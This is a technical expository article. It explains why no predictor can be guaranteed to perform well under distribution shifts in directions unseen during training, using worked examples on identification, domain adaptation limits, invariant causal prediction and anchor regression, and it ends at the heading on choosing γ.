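# Why no method can guarantee good predictions under kinds of shift that never occurred in training

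## Two models that agree in training and disagree at test time

Prediction under distribution shift means fitting a rule to data from one set of circumstances and relying on it in another. The rule, or predictor, uses measured variables X to predict an outcome Y. Ordinary statistical theory covers new cases from the same distribution as the old ones. It offers much less when a clinic replaces its measuring device, or when a laboratory repeats an experiment a year later on a new batch of cells, because the joint distribution of X and Y may have changed.

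If the data can change in any way at all between training and test, no method can guarantee good predictions, so researchers restrict the changes they consider. One common restriction is to assume that the causal mechanism that produces Y stays the same while outside forces change the X variables, and that the training data come from several environments (hospitals, batches, years) in which those forces differed. As Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, methods of this kind usually use the differences between environments to learn both a prediction rule that holds across all of them and the range of perturbations against which the rule offers protection. That range therefore leaves out any perturbation that never occurred in training. No method can add the missing perturbation without a further assumption, and the proof needs only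 two variables and some school algebra.

### A linear model of shifts

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work in a simple setting that already contains the whole difficulty. In every environment,

X = shift + η

Y = β*ᵀX + ξ

X is a list of measured variables, η (eta) is the ordinary variation that X has in every environment, and the shift is whatever a particular environment adds. The causal parameter β* is a list of coefficients, one for each variable, and β*ᵀX is the weighted sum β*₁X₁ + β*₂X₂ + … . ξ (xi) stands for every other influence on the outcome. These equations form a structural model, which means that the quantities on the right of each equation produce the variable on the left. Only the shift differs between environments. β* and the joint distribution of η and ξ stay the same, and the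 shift is statistically independent of η and ξ.

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) suggests reading X as the activity of one gene and Y as the activity of another, with a third, unmeasured gene regulating both. The data come from two experimental batches, and conditions in each batch raise or lower X. The hidden confounder, the unmeasured gene, appears in the equations above as a correlation between η and ξ.

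In a numerical example of this confounding from the same paper, X has an effect of exactly 1 on Y, but least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, gives a coefficient of about 1.66. The coefficient is too large because a high X is partly a sign that the hidden variable is high, and the hidden variable also raises Y. The extra 0.66 improves predictions as long as X varies for its usual reasons. If someone changes X from outside, the hidden variable does not change with it, and the extra 0.66 produces an error that grows with the size of the change.

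A shift is a vector, and the seen directions, written S, are the span of all the shifts that occurred in training. Suppose there are three variables, and some environments shift X₁ alone while others shift X₁ and X₂ together. Then S is the plane of X₁ and X₂, and the X₃ axis, at right angles to it, is unseen. Kostin and colleagues assume for convenience that one training environment has no shift. In an appendix they drop this assumption and take the directions from differences between environments, so a shift that is identical in every environment adds nothing to S. An environment where a variable only fluctuates more than it does elsewhere still adds a direction.

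The strength γ measures the size of a future shift relative to the training shifts. If the training environments moved one variable by +1 and −1, then γ = 5 allows that variable to move by up to √5, about 2.24, in either direction, because γ scales the squared size of a shift. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes γ as a multiplication factor on the heterogeneity in the observed data. In an unseen direction the observed heterogeneity is zero, and multiplying it by any γ still gives zero, so a guarantee in terms of γ covers no movement there. Kostin and colleagues need a separate number, γ′, for shifts in unseen directions.

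The error of a predictor f under one test distribution is the expected value of (Y − f(X))². Its worst-case risk is the largest such error over a stated set of test distributions. For a linear predictor with coefficients b, and for all shifts whose second moments stay within a bound M (a matrix that fixes both directions and strengths), Kostin and colleagues give the worst-case risk in closed form:

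(β* − b)ᵀ(Cov η + M)(β* − b) + 2(β* − b)ᵀCov(η, ξ) + Var ξ

This expression contains β* and the covariance of η with ξ. Nobody observes either, so an analyst can compute the worst-case risk only to the extent that the training data determine them.

Two structural models are observationally equivalent if they produce exactly the same training distributions of the observed variables. (Kostin and colleagues require only equal means and covariances; the pair of models below meets the stricter condition.) Equivalent models can still predict different outcomes after an intervention. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) point out in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that when this happens, each model may lead to a different worst-case problem with a different solution, and the training distribution alone does not determine which problem is the real one.

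### The example

Take two variables, X₁ and X₂. Their ordinary variations η₁ and η₂ each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Model A is

Y = X₁ + ξ

where ξ has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with each of η₁ and η₂. So β* = (1, 0): X₂ has no effect on Y and is associated with it only through a hidden confounder. There are two training environments of equal size. One adds +1 to X₁ and the other adds −1. Neither touches X₂, so throughout training X₂ = η₂.

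Model B is

Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + (ξ − 2η₂)

In model B, X₂ has a strong effect, and the noise term is ξ − 2η₂. This noise has variance 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, and its covariances with η₁ and η₂ are 0.5 and −1.5. Model B satisfies every condition of the setting, with β* = (1, 2) and the same noise distribution in all environments. In training, however, 2X₂ and −2η₂ cancel, so Y has the same value in both models for every case.

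The training data determine only the sum of the effect of X₂ and the confounding, which is the covariance of 0.5 between X₂ and Y. In model A, all of it is confounding. In model B, an effect of 2 and confounding of −1.5 add up to the same 0.5. The data do determine the coefficient of X₁, because X₁ shifted in training. The means of X₁ and Y both rise by 2 from one environment to the other, so the coefficient must be 1.

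At test time something moves X₂ by an amount v, so that X₂ = η₂ + v. Under model A the outcome is X₁ + ξ, as before. Under model B it is

X₁ + 2(η₂ + v) + ξ − 2η₂ = X₁ + ξ + 2v

The inputs X have the same distribution under both models, and the outcomes differ by 2v.

Let f be any predictor whatever. The method that produced f had the same training data under A as under B, so it returns the same f. Write u for the error Y − f(X) in some test case under model A. In the matching case under model B the error is u + c, with c = 2v. For every number u,

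u² + (u + c)² = 2(u + c/2)² + c²/2 ≥ c²/2

The two expected squared errors over test cases sum to at least c²/2 = 2v², so at least one of them is v² or more. When v = 10, that lower bound is 100.

If we knew which model was true, we could use its causal predictor, whose error does not depend on v. Under A, that predictor is X₁ and its error is 1. Under B, it is X₁ + 2X₂ and its error is 3. The table gives the errors of these two predictors and three other rules at v = 10, with X₁ still moving by ±1 as in training.

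| Predictor | Training error | Test error if A is true | Test error if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (causal in A) | 1 | 1 | 401 |
| X₁ + 2X₂ (causal in B) | 3 | 403 | 3 |
| 1.25X₁ + 0.5X₂ (least squares) | 0.625 | 25.625 | 225.625 |
| X₁ + X₂ | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 1.25X₁ + 0.5X₂ + 5 (tuned to v = 10) | 25.625 | 100.625 | 100.625 |

Training error does not predict test error here. Least squares has the lowest training error of any linear rule, but its test error is 225.625 if B is true. The rule X₁ + X₂ has the same training error as the causal predictor of A, and its test error is equally bad under both models. The last rule's error is within one percent of the lower bound of 100, so the bound is nearly exact.

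Nothing is special about the coefficient 2. For any number a, the model

Y = X₁ + aX₂ + (ξ − aη₂)

reproduces the training data of model A. At test its outcomes differ from those of A by av, and the same inequality gives a floor of a²v²/4. With a = 20 and v = 10 that is 10,000. As a grows the floor grows without limit, for any v other than zero. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in the linear setting, this is how the equivalent models arise in general: one may add to β* any vector at right angles to S, provided one adjusts the noise to compensate. In the example that leaves exactly the models with β* = (1, a).

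Whether these models disagree depends on which variable shifts, not on the size of the shift. If X₁ shifts by 1,000 and X₂ is left alone, all of them still produce identical data, because X₂ still equals η₂. Anchor regression, a method from 2018, bases its guarantee on that agreement. If X₂ shifts by even 0.1, their data differ.

### What the argument needs, and what it does without

This argument is a form of Le Cam's two-point method. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes the usual version, which looks for two parameter values that are far apart but induce nearly indistinguishable observations. An estimator that was accurate for both would give a test that tells them apart, and no such test exists. In most applications, a large enough sample will separate the two because their distributions differ slightly. Here the two training distributions are identical,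 so an analyst with infinitely many cases would know the training distribution perfectly and still be no closer to knowing a.

The same problem arises outside causal prediction. *Shape without scale* (Qi, 2026) studies how to estimate crash risk from near misses in traffic when sensors distort the measured severity of each near miss. Two models give exactly the same distribution of measurements, but the probability of a dangerous encounter is 77.8 percent higher in one than in the other. Qi concludes that no estimator of that probability can be uniformly consistent, that is, none can converge to the truth at a rate that holds for every model in the class. The shape of the severity distribution near contact can still be recovered, much as the coefficient of X₁ can here.

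The inequality holds case by case, so it applies whether f is linear, a deep network or a randomized rule, and whether or not the noise is normally distributed. Adding more environments of the same kind would not help either, since a thousand more hospitals that all differ in X₁ would not narrow the possible values of a.

Knowing v does not help. An analyst who learns in advance that X₂ will rise by exactly 10 can do no better than hedge, as in the last row of the table. Collecting inputs from the test environment does not help either, because X has the same distribution under both models. Many methods for coping with shift rely on such unlabelled test data, meaning inputs without outcomes. From these data an analyst can learn that X₂ has moved and by how much, but not how the move affects Y. A single test case with its outcome would nearly always settle the choice between A and B at v =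 10, because the two models' outcomes are 20 apart and the unpredictable part of Y has a standard deviation below 1. One training environment in which X₂ had moved would also settle it, given enough data.

The argument relies on two assumptions: X₂ may be subject to hidden confounding, and a can take any value. It fails without the first, because if η₂ could not be correlated with the noise in Y, a would have to be 0.5, the coefficient that least squares assigns to X₂.

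Large values of a give implausible models. With a = 2,000, an effect with a standard deviation of 2,000 would have to cancel almost perfectly against a noise term of about the same size, leaving an outcome whose standard deviation in training is 2. Few scientists would take such a model seriously, and they would be right to doubt any floor that depends on it. But excluding it requires an assumption about the world that the training data do not supply. The problem also remains under a mild version of the exclusion. With a = 1, the noise term ξ − η₂ has variance 1 and covariances of 0.5 and −0.5 with η₁ and η₂, so the confounding is exactly as strong as in model A, with one sign reversed. Anyone who accepts confounding as strong as A's has to accept this model too. For these two models, the floor at v = 10 is 25, while the causal predictor of each has an error of 1.

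### Absolute error and error relative to the best

An error of 100 indicates failure only if a lower error was possible. If independent noise with variance 10,000 is added to Y, every predictor will have an error of at least 10,000 in both training and test, even one built with full knowledge of the true model. Subtracting the error of the best predictor separates error due to noise from error due to ignorance of the true model. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this difference regret, which is the risk of a predictor under a distribution minus the lowest risk that any predictor in the class attains under that distribution.

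Worst-case risk and worst-case regret can lead to different choices of predictor. In one of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, the test data are either always 0.1 or fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and the forecast must be either 0.3 or 0.6. The forecast 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.04 in the first case and 0.29 in the second, while 0.6 has 0.25 and 0.26. Worst-case risk is slightly lower for 0.6, although 0.25 of its error on the coin is the coin's own variance. Worst-case regret is much lower for 0.3, at 0.03 against 0.21.

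Later papers report the same effect. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) warns that when researchers combine trials from several sites, minimising worst-case risk can overfit to a few noisy ones. In an example in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024), the worst-case criterion may return a predictor with an error of one half under all four possible shifts, because no predictor has a lower worst-case error.

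Agarwal and Zhang point out that regret is not always the better guide. They construct a case in which it favours a predictor with errors of 0.5 on one distribution and 0.9 on another over a predictor with errors of just above 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. This happens because a third candidate, useless overall, has zero error on the first distribution, so regret there is measured against zero.

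The literature on unseen shifts uses both absolute and relative measures of risk. Kostin and colleagues use an absolute measure, the largest worst-case risk over all observationally equivalent models. Christiansen and colleagues use a relative one in their definition of distribution generalization. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is a single predictor, chosen from the training distribution alone, whose worst-case risk under each equivalent model is within ε of the lowest attainable for that model.

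In the two-variable example, no predictor does well by either standard. Suppose X₂ can shift by up to 10 in either direction while X₁ moves as in training. By the closed form above, the lowest worst-case risk of a linear predictor is 0.87 if A is true and 2.85 if B is true. Any single predictor has a worst-case risk of at least 100 under one of the two models, which is at least 97 more than the lowest for that model.

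We can make a tighter comparison when the shift is known. Someone who knew both the model and v would use a linear rule with an error of 0.625. The rules for A and B would differ by the constant 2v, so no predictor can be close to both. Applying the inequality for u to a predictor's distances from the two rules shows that its error exceeds the best by at least v² under one of the models. The last row of the table therefore splits into 0.625 for noise and 100 for not knowing which model is true.

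The choice of comparison matters most for weak shifts. The causal predictor is the wrong standard for a shift of size 1. Christiansen and colleagues show that it is the unique best linear predictor when shifts are unbounded in every direction, but that others can beat it when shifts are bounded. With a = 20 and v = 1, the floor is 100, while the causal predictor of that model has an error of 381 because the noise in its equation is so large, so a comparison with it shows no failure. Compared with the best rule for the model and the shift, the loss is still at least 100 under one of the two models.

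A relative failure may also be too small to matter. For v = 0.1, the floor between models A and B is 0.01, on top of noise of about 0.6. No user of the predictor would notice, but distribution generalization still fails because the definition must hold for every ε. The worst effect of an unseen shift of a given size depends on how large a value of a the analyst is willing to allow.

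## What was known before 2018: the rank condition and the limits of domain adaptation

In the 1940s economists found that some coefficients cannot be determined with any amount of data. They wanted to estimate equations such as a demand curve from markets where price and quantity determine each other, which makes the noise in an equation correlate with its predictors. In 1949 Tjalling Koopmans divided the work into two steps. The first infers the joint distribution from the observations, and more data make it more accurate. The second infers the parameters of the structural equations from that distribution, and economists call the difficulty in this step the identification problem. The choice between models A and B in the two-variable example belongs entirely to the second step.

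### One equation for each instrument

The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is an observed quantity Z that affects the predictors, has no direct effect on Y and is independent of the noise ξ. A batch or hospital label can serve as one. Anderson and Rubin (1949), in *Estimation of the Parameters of a Single Equation in a Complete System*, gave a method for estimating one equation of a linear system when the analyst knows that some of its coefficients are zero. Outside variables with zero coefficients in the equation for Y supply the instruments, because they can influence Y only through the predictors.

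Take one instrument and two predictors, with Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ξ. Since Z is independent of ξ, taking the covariance of both sides with Z removes the noise:

Cov(Z, Y) = β₁Cov(Z, X₁) + β₂Cov(Z, X₂)

The training distribution determines all three covariances. Write c for the one on the left and π₁ and π₂ for the two on the right. This leaves one linear equation, c = π₁β₁ + π₂β₂, in two unknowns, and its solutions are

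(β₁, β₂) = c/(π₁² + π₂²) · (π₁, π₂) + t · (−π₂, π₁), for any number t.

The instrument moves the predictors along the direction (π₁, π₂). The equation determines the component of β along this direction, but the perpendicular component can take any value.

In the running example, Z is the batch label, +1 or −1, and it moves only X₁. Then π₁ = 1, π₂ = 0 and c = 1, so β₁ = 1 and β₂ is free. Suppose instead that the batches had moved X₁ by ±1 and X₂ by ±2 together, with true coefficients (1, 0). The equation becomes β₁ + 2β₂ = 1, and its solutions include (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (−1, 1) and (−3, 2). Both variables moved in training, yet the data determine neither coefficient. A future shift of 5 in X₁ and 10 in X₂ raises Y by 5 under all four solutions, but a shift of 10 in X₂ alone raises Y by 0, 5, 10 and 20, respectively.

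The same argument holds with more variables. Each instrument contributes one equation, so q instruments and d predictors give q equations in d unknowns. These equations have a unique solution exactly when the q × d matrix of covariances between instruments and predictors has rank d, which is called the rank condition. It requires at least as many instruments as predictors, but that many may not be enough. For example, a second instrument that moved X₁ by ±3 and X₂ by ±6 would add only 3β₁ + 6β₂ = 3, which is the old equation multiplied by three.

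When the rank is r, the data determine r combinations of the coefficients and leave the rest undetermined, as in Kostin and colleagues' set of equivalent models.

Anderson and Rubin's confidence regions reveal a shortage of instruments in finite samples. To test a candidate b, the analyst computes Y − bᵀX and checks whether the instruments predict it. If b is correct, the remainder is noise that the instruments do not predict. The region consists of all candidates that pass this test. With one instrument and two predictors, the sample covariance between the instrument and Y − bᵀX is exactly zero along a line of candidates, so the region is unbounded at every sample size. Anderson and Rubin's later paper, *The Asymptotic Properties of Estimates of the Parameters of a Single Equation*, showed that the regions remain valid in large samples under weaker conditions than the original ones.

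With more instruments than predictors, one can also test the assumption that the instruments have no direct effect on Y, because the equations for b may then have no solution. Anderson and Rubin used this to construct a test. With one instrument and two predictors, some b always fits, so the data cannot be used to test the assumption.

### Labels in one place, predictions in another

Learning theorists found another limit while studying a problem called domain adaptation. A learner has labelled data from a source distribution, such as emails from one mailbox marked as spam or not. It must classify cases from a target distribution, such as another mailbox, from which it has only unlabelled inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions about the two distributions are enough for the learner to succeed. They counted a learner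 as successful if, given large enough samples, its error on the target came within any chosen margin of the lowest error in a fixed class of classifiers, with any chosen probability below 1.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) examines three assumptions. Covariate shift means that the probability of each label given the input is the same in source and target. Closeness means that the two distributions give nearly equal probability to every region on which two classifiers in the hypothesis class can disagree. Joint low error means that a single classifier in the class has low error on both distributions.

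A 2006 result had already shown that a classifier with low source error also has low target error if the two input distributions are close and some single classifier has low error on both. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) states the bound: a classifier's target error is at most its source error, plus a measure of the distance between the input distributions, plus the lowest combined error that one classifier attains on both. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either assumption. If either is missing, there are a source and a target such that, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling rule consistent with the remaining assumptions gives a target error of at least one half, no better than random guessing, with probability at least one half.

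Another construction drops the assumption that some classifier has low error on both source and target. It uses 2,000 equally spaced points on a line. The source occupies the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target occupies the even-numbered ones. The classifiers are thresholds, which assign label 1 to everything left of a cut-off, so two of them disagree on an interval. The numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so its probabilities under source and target differ by at most 0.001. Suppose one labelling rule gives 0 on every point, and another gives 0 on the odd points and 1 on the even points. Both match the source labels, and covariate shift holds under both because no input occurs in both source and target.

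The learner receives the same data whichever rule is true. At each target point its classifier is wrong under exactly one of the two rules, so the two error rates add up to 1. At least one of them is therefore one half or more on every sample, so under one of the rules the error rate is at least one half with probability at least one half. The argument for models A and B has the same structure.

In the example without closeness, the target lies entirely in a narrow strip at the right end of the line, covering the last 1 percent. The source covers the whole line and has label 1 everywhere except on the 2 percent just before the strip, where it has label 0. Inside the strip, source and target again occupy alternating points. One rule labels every target point 1, and the other labels them all 0. Under either rule, some threshold has low error on both distributions. Predicting 1 everywhere suits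 the first rule and is wrong on 2 percent of the source, while predicting 0 from the start of the zeros onward suits the second and is wrong on 1 percent.

Ben-David and colleagues use a similar pair of tasks to show the limits of reweighting, a popular method that gives more weight to source cases in regions where target cases are common. Reweighting lowers the target error from 1 to 0 in one task and raises it from 0 to 1 in the other, but the two tasks can't be told apart from the training data.

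One could object that these examples rely on source and target never sharing an input. Overlap does help. If every input has at least, say, half as much probability under the source as under the target, then under covariate shift a classifier's target error is at most twice its source error. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the sample sizes can still be impractical. They assumed covariate shift, this same overlap of one half, and a known class of classifiers that contains a perfect one for the target. The class has VC dimension 1, which means that it is very simple, and in ordinary learning the number of cases needed for such a class does not depend on how many inputs are possible. Yet no algorithm succeeds on all such problems if its labelled and unlabelled samples together number fewer than

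√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

where N is the number of possible inputs, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. Black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have N = 2¹⁰⁰. With ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 10¹⁵ images. Ben-David and Urner also found settings where nearly all of the required sample can consist of unlabelled target cases, which usually cost less.

If nearby inputs rarely have different labels and the overlap holds, copying the label of the nearest source case also has an error guarantee. The part of the error bound that depends on sample size shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+1)) for m labelled cases and d input dimensions. With nine dimensions, halving that part takes 1,024 times as many cases.

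This limit concerns regions without labels, whereas the limit for models A and B concerns directions in which nothing perturbed the system. In domain adaptation under covariate shift, the rule from inputs to labels stays fixed, so labelled cases from the empty region would reveal it, whichever environment they came from. In the two-variable example, there may be no empty region. If the noise is normally distributed, labelled training cases cover every value of X₂, including those that occur after a test shift of 0.1. The shift instead changes the relation between X and Y. When X₂ shifts by v, the best linear rule falls by 0.5v under model A and rises by 1.5v under model B, so the covariate shift assumption fails under both.

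### Invariant causal prediction

To use instrumental variables, an analyst must know which variables the instruments may affect. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed a method that requires only that the data be divided into environments. Its main version assumes no hidden confounding and that no environment interferes with Y directly. Under these assumptions, the regression of Y on all its direct causes has the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment. Regressions on other sets of variables often change from one environment to the next.

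The method tests every set of predictors, including the empty one. The faster variant fits one regression per set to the pooled data, compares the means and variances of the residuals between environments, and rejects the set if they differ too much. The method returns the variables that belong to every set it has not rejected. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time, then with probability at least 95 percent the output contains no false cause. This is because the set of true causes is kept with at least that probability, and whenever it is kept, every variable in the output must belong to it.

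The same intersection explains why the output is often small. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, and the environments shift only X₁. The method rejects the empty set and {X₂}, because the mean of Y and the residual Y − X₂ both shift with X₁. It accepts {X₁, X₂}. It also accepts {X₁}, because Y − X₁ equals X₂ plus noise, which has the same distribution in every environment. The intersection is {X₁}, which omits X₂ even though X₂ is also a cause of Y. If nothing had shifted, the method would have accepted the empty set and the output would have been empty, as always happens with a single environment.

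Intervening on every predictor does not guarantee that the method finds the causes of Y. In one example from Peters and colleagues, Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, and X₂ = −X₁ + a separate noise term distributed like X₁. One experiment sets X₁ to its average, zero, and another does the same to X₂. Y has the same distribution in both experiments and in the undisturbed data, so the empty set of predictors passes the invariance test and the method identifies no causes. The example depends on an exact cancellation. Peters and colleagues prove that the method finds all the causes, given enough data, if separate experiments set each predictor to a value other than its average, or if one environment changes the noise in all predictors at once. A single intervention is also enough, for almost all values of the coefficients, if it acts on a cause of Y that is influenced by all the other causes and influences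 none of them. Without hidden confounding, correlations among the predictors provide information that counting instruments misses.

Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, observes that the general results require perturbations of essentially all variables and that intersecting the accepted sets is often conservative. For example, Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and looked for causes of obtaining a bachelor's degree. The method accepted 1,565 of 8,192 possible sets of attributes, and only two attributes had a 90 percent confidence interval that excluded zero: a pupil's achievement test score and a father without a college degree. In yeast data covering 6,170 genes, the method produced eight predicted effects that gene-deletion experiments could check. Six were correct, compared with a success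 rate of 9.2 percent for random guesses.

Peters and colleagues also describe a version of the method for hidden confounding. It accepts a set if some coefficients on its variables give Y − bᵀX the same distribution in every environment. In the two-variable example this requires b₁ = 1 and allows any b₂, so the accepted sets are {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} and the output is {X₁}. That is correct under both model A and model B, because X₁ is a cause in both. Leaving X₂ out of the output does not imply that X₂ has no effect, whereas a predictor must give X₂ some coefficient, even if it is zero.

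Environments that change the variance of the predictors can identify more coefficients than there are instruments. Textbook instrumental-variable estimation with one two-valued instrument can handle only one predictor, and the instrument must change that predictor's mean. Peters and colleagues prove that one extra environment identifies all the coefficients if it adds independent noise to the predictors in every direction, even though no mean changes. If a third environment in the running example adds noise of variance 3 to X₂, the covariance of X₂ with Y stays at 0.5 under model A and rises to 6.5 under model B. If no noise is added in some direction, the coefficients in that direction remain undetermined, as they do with too few instruments.

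### The causal parameter as full protection

Bühlmann credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with recognising in 1943 that causal variables have an invariant relation to the outcome. The case for using causes in prediction rests on this invariance. The causal parameter has the same error under every shift, and it has the lowest worst-case risk when shifts may be arbitrarily large in every direction.

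Christiansen and colleagues recount that several researchers recommended causal models for prediction under shift. By 2017 the accepted view was that the causal parameter gives full protection if the data identify it. With hidden confounding, identification required either the rank condition or perturbations of the variables' spread in every direction. If the environments had shifted only some of the variables, neither instrumental variables nor invariant causal prediction gave a worst-case guarantee for prediction.

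## Anchor regression in 2018: stronger shifts, same directions

Instrumental variables and invariant causal prediction aim to recover β*. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead looked for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over shifts that may be stronger than the training shifts but have the same directions. The training data determine that predictor even when they don't determine β*.

### The objective

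Anchor regression uses the predictors X, the outcome Y and an anchor variable A, such as a batch label, which influences the system from outside and which nothing in the system influences. The analyst needs A only during training. For any coefficients b, the residual Y − bᵀX splits into two uncorrelated parts. The anchor explains one part, which for a batch label is the mean residual in each batch. The other part is whatever remains after subtracting that mean. With all variables centred at zero over the pooled data, the method picks the b that minimises

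E[(remaining part)²] + γ · E[(part explained by A)²]

With γ = 1 this sum is the ordinary mean squared error, so the method reduces to least squares on the pooled data. With γ = 0 it ignores the differences between batches. As γ grows it approaches two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variable estimator, provided that estimator has a unique value. Martin Emil Jakobsen noticed that the formula coincides with the k-class estimators, which econometricians proposed in the late 1950s for estimating structural coefficients. The 2018 paper added a guarantee for prediction.

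In the two-variable example, with A = +1 in one batch and −1 in the other, coefficients b₁ and b₂ leave the residual

(1 − b₁)A + (1 − b₁)η₁ − b₂η₂ + ξ

The anchor explains (1 − b₁)A, and the objective works out as

(1 + γ)(1 − b₁)² + (1 − b₁) + b₂² − b₂ + 1

Its minimum is 0.75 − 0.25/(1 + γ), at b = (1 + 0.5/(1 + γ), 0.5). The next subsection proves that this value is also the worst-case risk over shifts of X₁ by up to √γ.

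| γ | Largest shift of X₁ | Anchor regression | Its worst-case risk | Pooled least squares (1.25, 0.5) | Causal predictor of A (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.563 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1.25, 0.5) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | (1.05, 0.5) | 0.725 | 1.125 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | (1.005, 0.5) | 0.748 | 6.813 | 1 |

In this example, setting γ = 9 raises the training error only from 0.625 to 0.705 and lowers the worst-case risk for a threefold shift from 1.125 to 0.725. The worst-case risk of the best rule stays below 0.75 however strong the shifts of X₁ become.

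The second coefficient is 0.5 in every row because γ multiplies only (1 − b₁)². The training data give no information about how Y responds to a shift of X₂, so the method leaves that coefficient at its least-squares value and protects against such a shift no better than least squares does.

An analyst can compute the solution with ordinary least-squares software by multiplying each batch's means of X and Y by √γ, leaving the deviations from those means unchanged, and running least squares on the altered data. With γ = 9, the batch means of X₁ and Y move from ±1 to ±3, and least squares returns 1.05 and 0.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the altered data as artificial perturbed data. The method amplifies the shifts that occurred and then fits a line.

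### Why the penalty equals a worst case

The proof takes four steps. In the linear model of the earlier sections, the anchor produces the shift, so

X = MA + η

Y = β*ᵀX + ξ

The matrix M has one column for each component of A, showing how far that component moves each predictor. The column space of M (all combinations of its columns) contains every shift that the anchor can produce. This column space is the space S of seen directions, provided that the components of A all vary and none is a fixed combination of the others. The noise terms η and ξ have mean zero and are independent of A.

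Step one rewrites the residual. With w = β* − b,

Y − bᵀX = wᵀMA + (wᵀη + ξ)

Since η and ξ average to zero in every environment, wᵀMA is the part the anchor explains, and wᵀη + ξ is the rest.

Step two replaces the training shift MA with a test shift δ that is independent of the noise. The residual becomes wᵀδ + (wᵀη + ξ). Squaring it gives a cross term whose average is zero, which leaves

test error = E[(wᵀδ)²] + E[(wᵀη + ξ)²]

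The shift has no influence on the last term, which is the same as in training.

Step three limits the test shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow every δ that satisfies

E[δδᵀ] ≼ γ · E[(MA)(MA)ᵀ]

The symbol ≼ compares two matrices. The inequality means that for every vector u, the average of (uᵀδ)² is at most γ times the average of (uᵀMA)². Choosing u = w gives

E[(wᵀδ)²] ≤ γ · E[(wᵀMA)²]

Step four shows that some allowed shift reaches this limit. The shift δ = √γ · MA, a training shift stretched by the factor √γ, does so exactly. The worst-case risk is therefore

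E[(wᵀη + ξ)²] + γ · E[(wᵀMA)²]

This is the anchor regression objective. Minimising it is the same as minimising the worst-case risk, and its minimum value gives the size of that risk.

The column-space condition enters in step three. If a vector u is at right angles to every column of M, then uᵀMA is zero in every environment. The inequality therefore limits the average of (uᵀδ)² to γ times zero, so an allowed shift has no component along u, however large γ is.

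Without that condition the proof would fail at u = w. The part of w that lies in S can be detected in training because it makes the mean residual differ between environments, but the part perpendicular to S does not affect the mean residuals. If δ could move along that perpendicular part, the test error would contain a term that depends on the component of β* perpendicular to S, which can take any value among the equivalent models of the earlier sections. In the example this term is (a − b₂)²v², where a is the unknown effect of X₂ and v is the size of its shift.

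Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the identity for a more general model. Predictors, outcome and hidden variables may influence one another in any linear pattern, including feedback loops, as long as the equations have a unique solution. The anchor may shift any of these variables. Every residual is still a fixed weighted sum of noise and shifts, so the same four steps work with a different w.

### Why γ can grow without limit

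The vector w contains β*, but an analyst can compute the objective without knowing β*, because both parts of the residual depend only on b and the observed X, Y and A. Two observationally equivalent models therefore give the same worst-case risk for every b and γ. Models A and B differ with respect to X₂ but have identical entries in the anchor regression and least-squares columns of the table.

As γ increases, the objective puts a heavier penalty on any b whose mean residual differs between environments. In the limit, the only b left are those whose mean residual is zero in every environment. These are the solutions of the instrumental-variable equations, which in the example have b₁ = 1 and any b₂. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that a coefficient vector is in this set exactly when its residual has the same distribution under every shift in the column space of M, however large. The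 method chooses the vector in this set with the lowest training error.

Under instrumental-variable assumptions, the causal parameter is also in that set, but the method does not have to find it to protect against the seen shifts, because those shifts affect all members of the set in the same way. In the example, the limit is (1, 0.5), which is not the causal predictor of either A or B. Its error is 0.75 under both models for any shift of X₁, while the causal predictors have errors of 1 and 3.

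The ceiling exists only if some b makes the mean residual zero everywhere. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this the projectability condition, and an analyst can test it on data. It holds whenever there are no more anchor components than predictors and the covariance matrix between anchors and predictors has full rank. With more anchors, it can fail. For example, if one anchor moves the only predictor and another moves Y directly, no choice of b removes the movement in Y, and the worst-case risk grows in proportion to γ.

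A second study also gives the same limiting coefficients, even if its shifts are quite different, provided those shifts lie in the same column space and its noise has the same covariance up to a scale factor.

A coefficient that stays the same for every γ is not necessarily a causal effect. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if γ = 0 and the limit of large γ give the same coefficients, these are the total causal effects of the predictors on Y, given some further conditions. One condition is that an anchor acts on every predictor. Suppose the confounding of X₁ in model A disappeared while that of X₂ remained. Anchor regression would then return (1, 0.5) for every γ, although X₂ has no effect on Y. The coefficient of X₂ would be stable because no anchor acts on X₂.

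### Choosing γ

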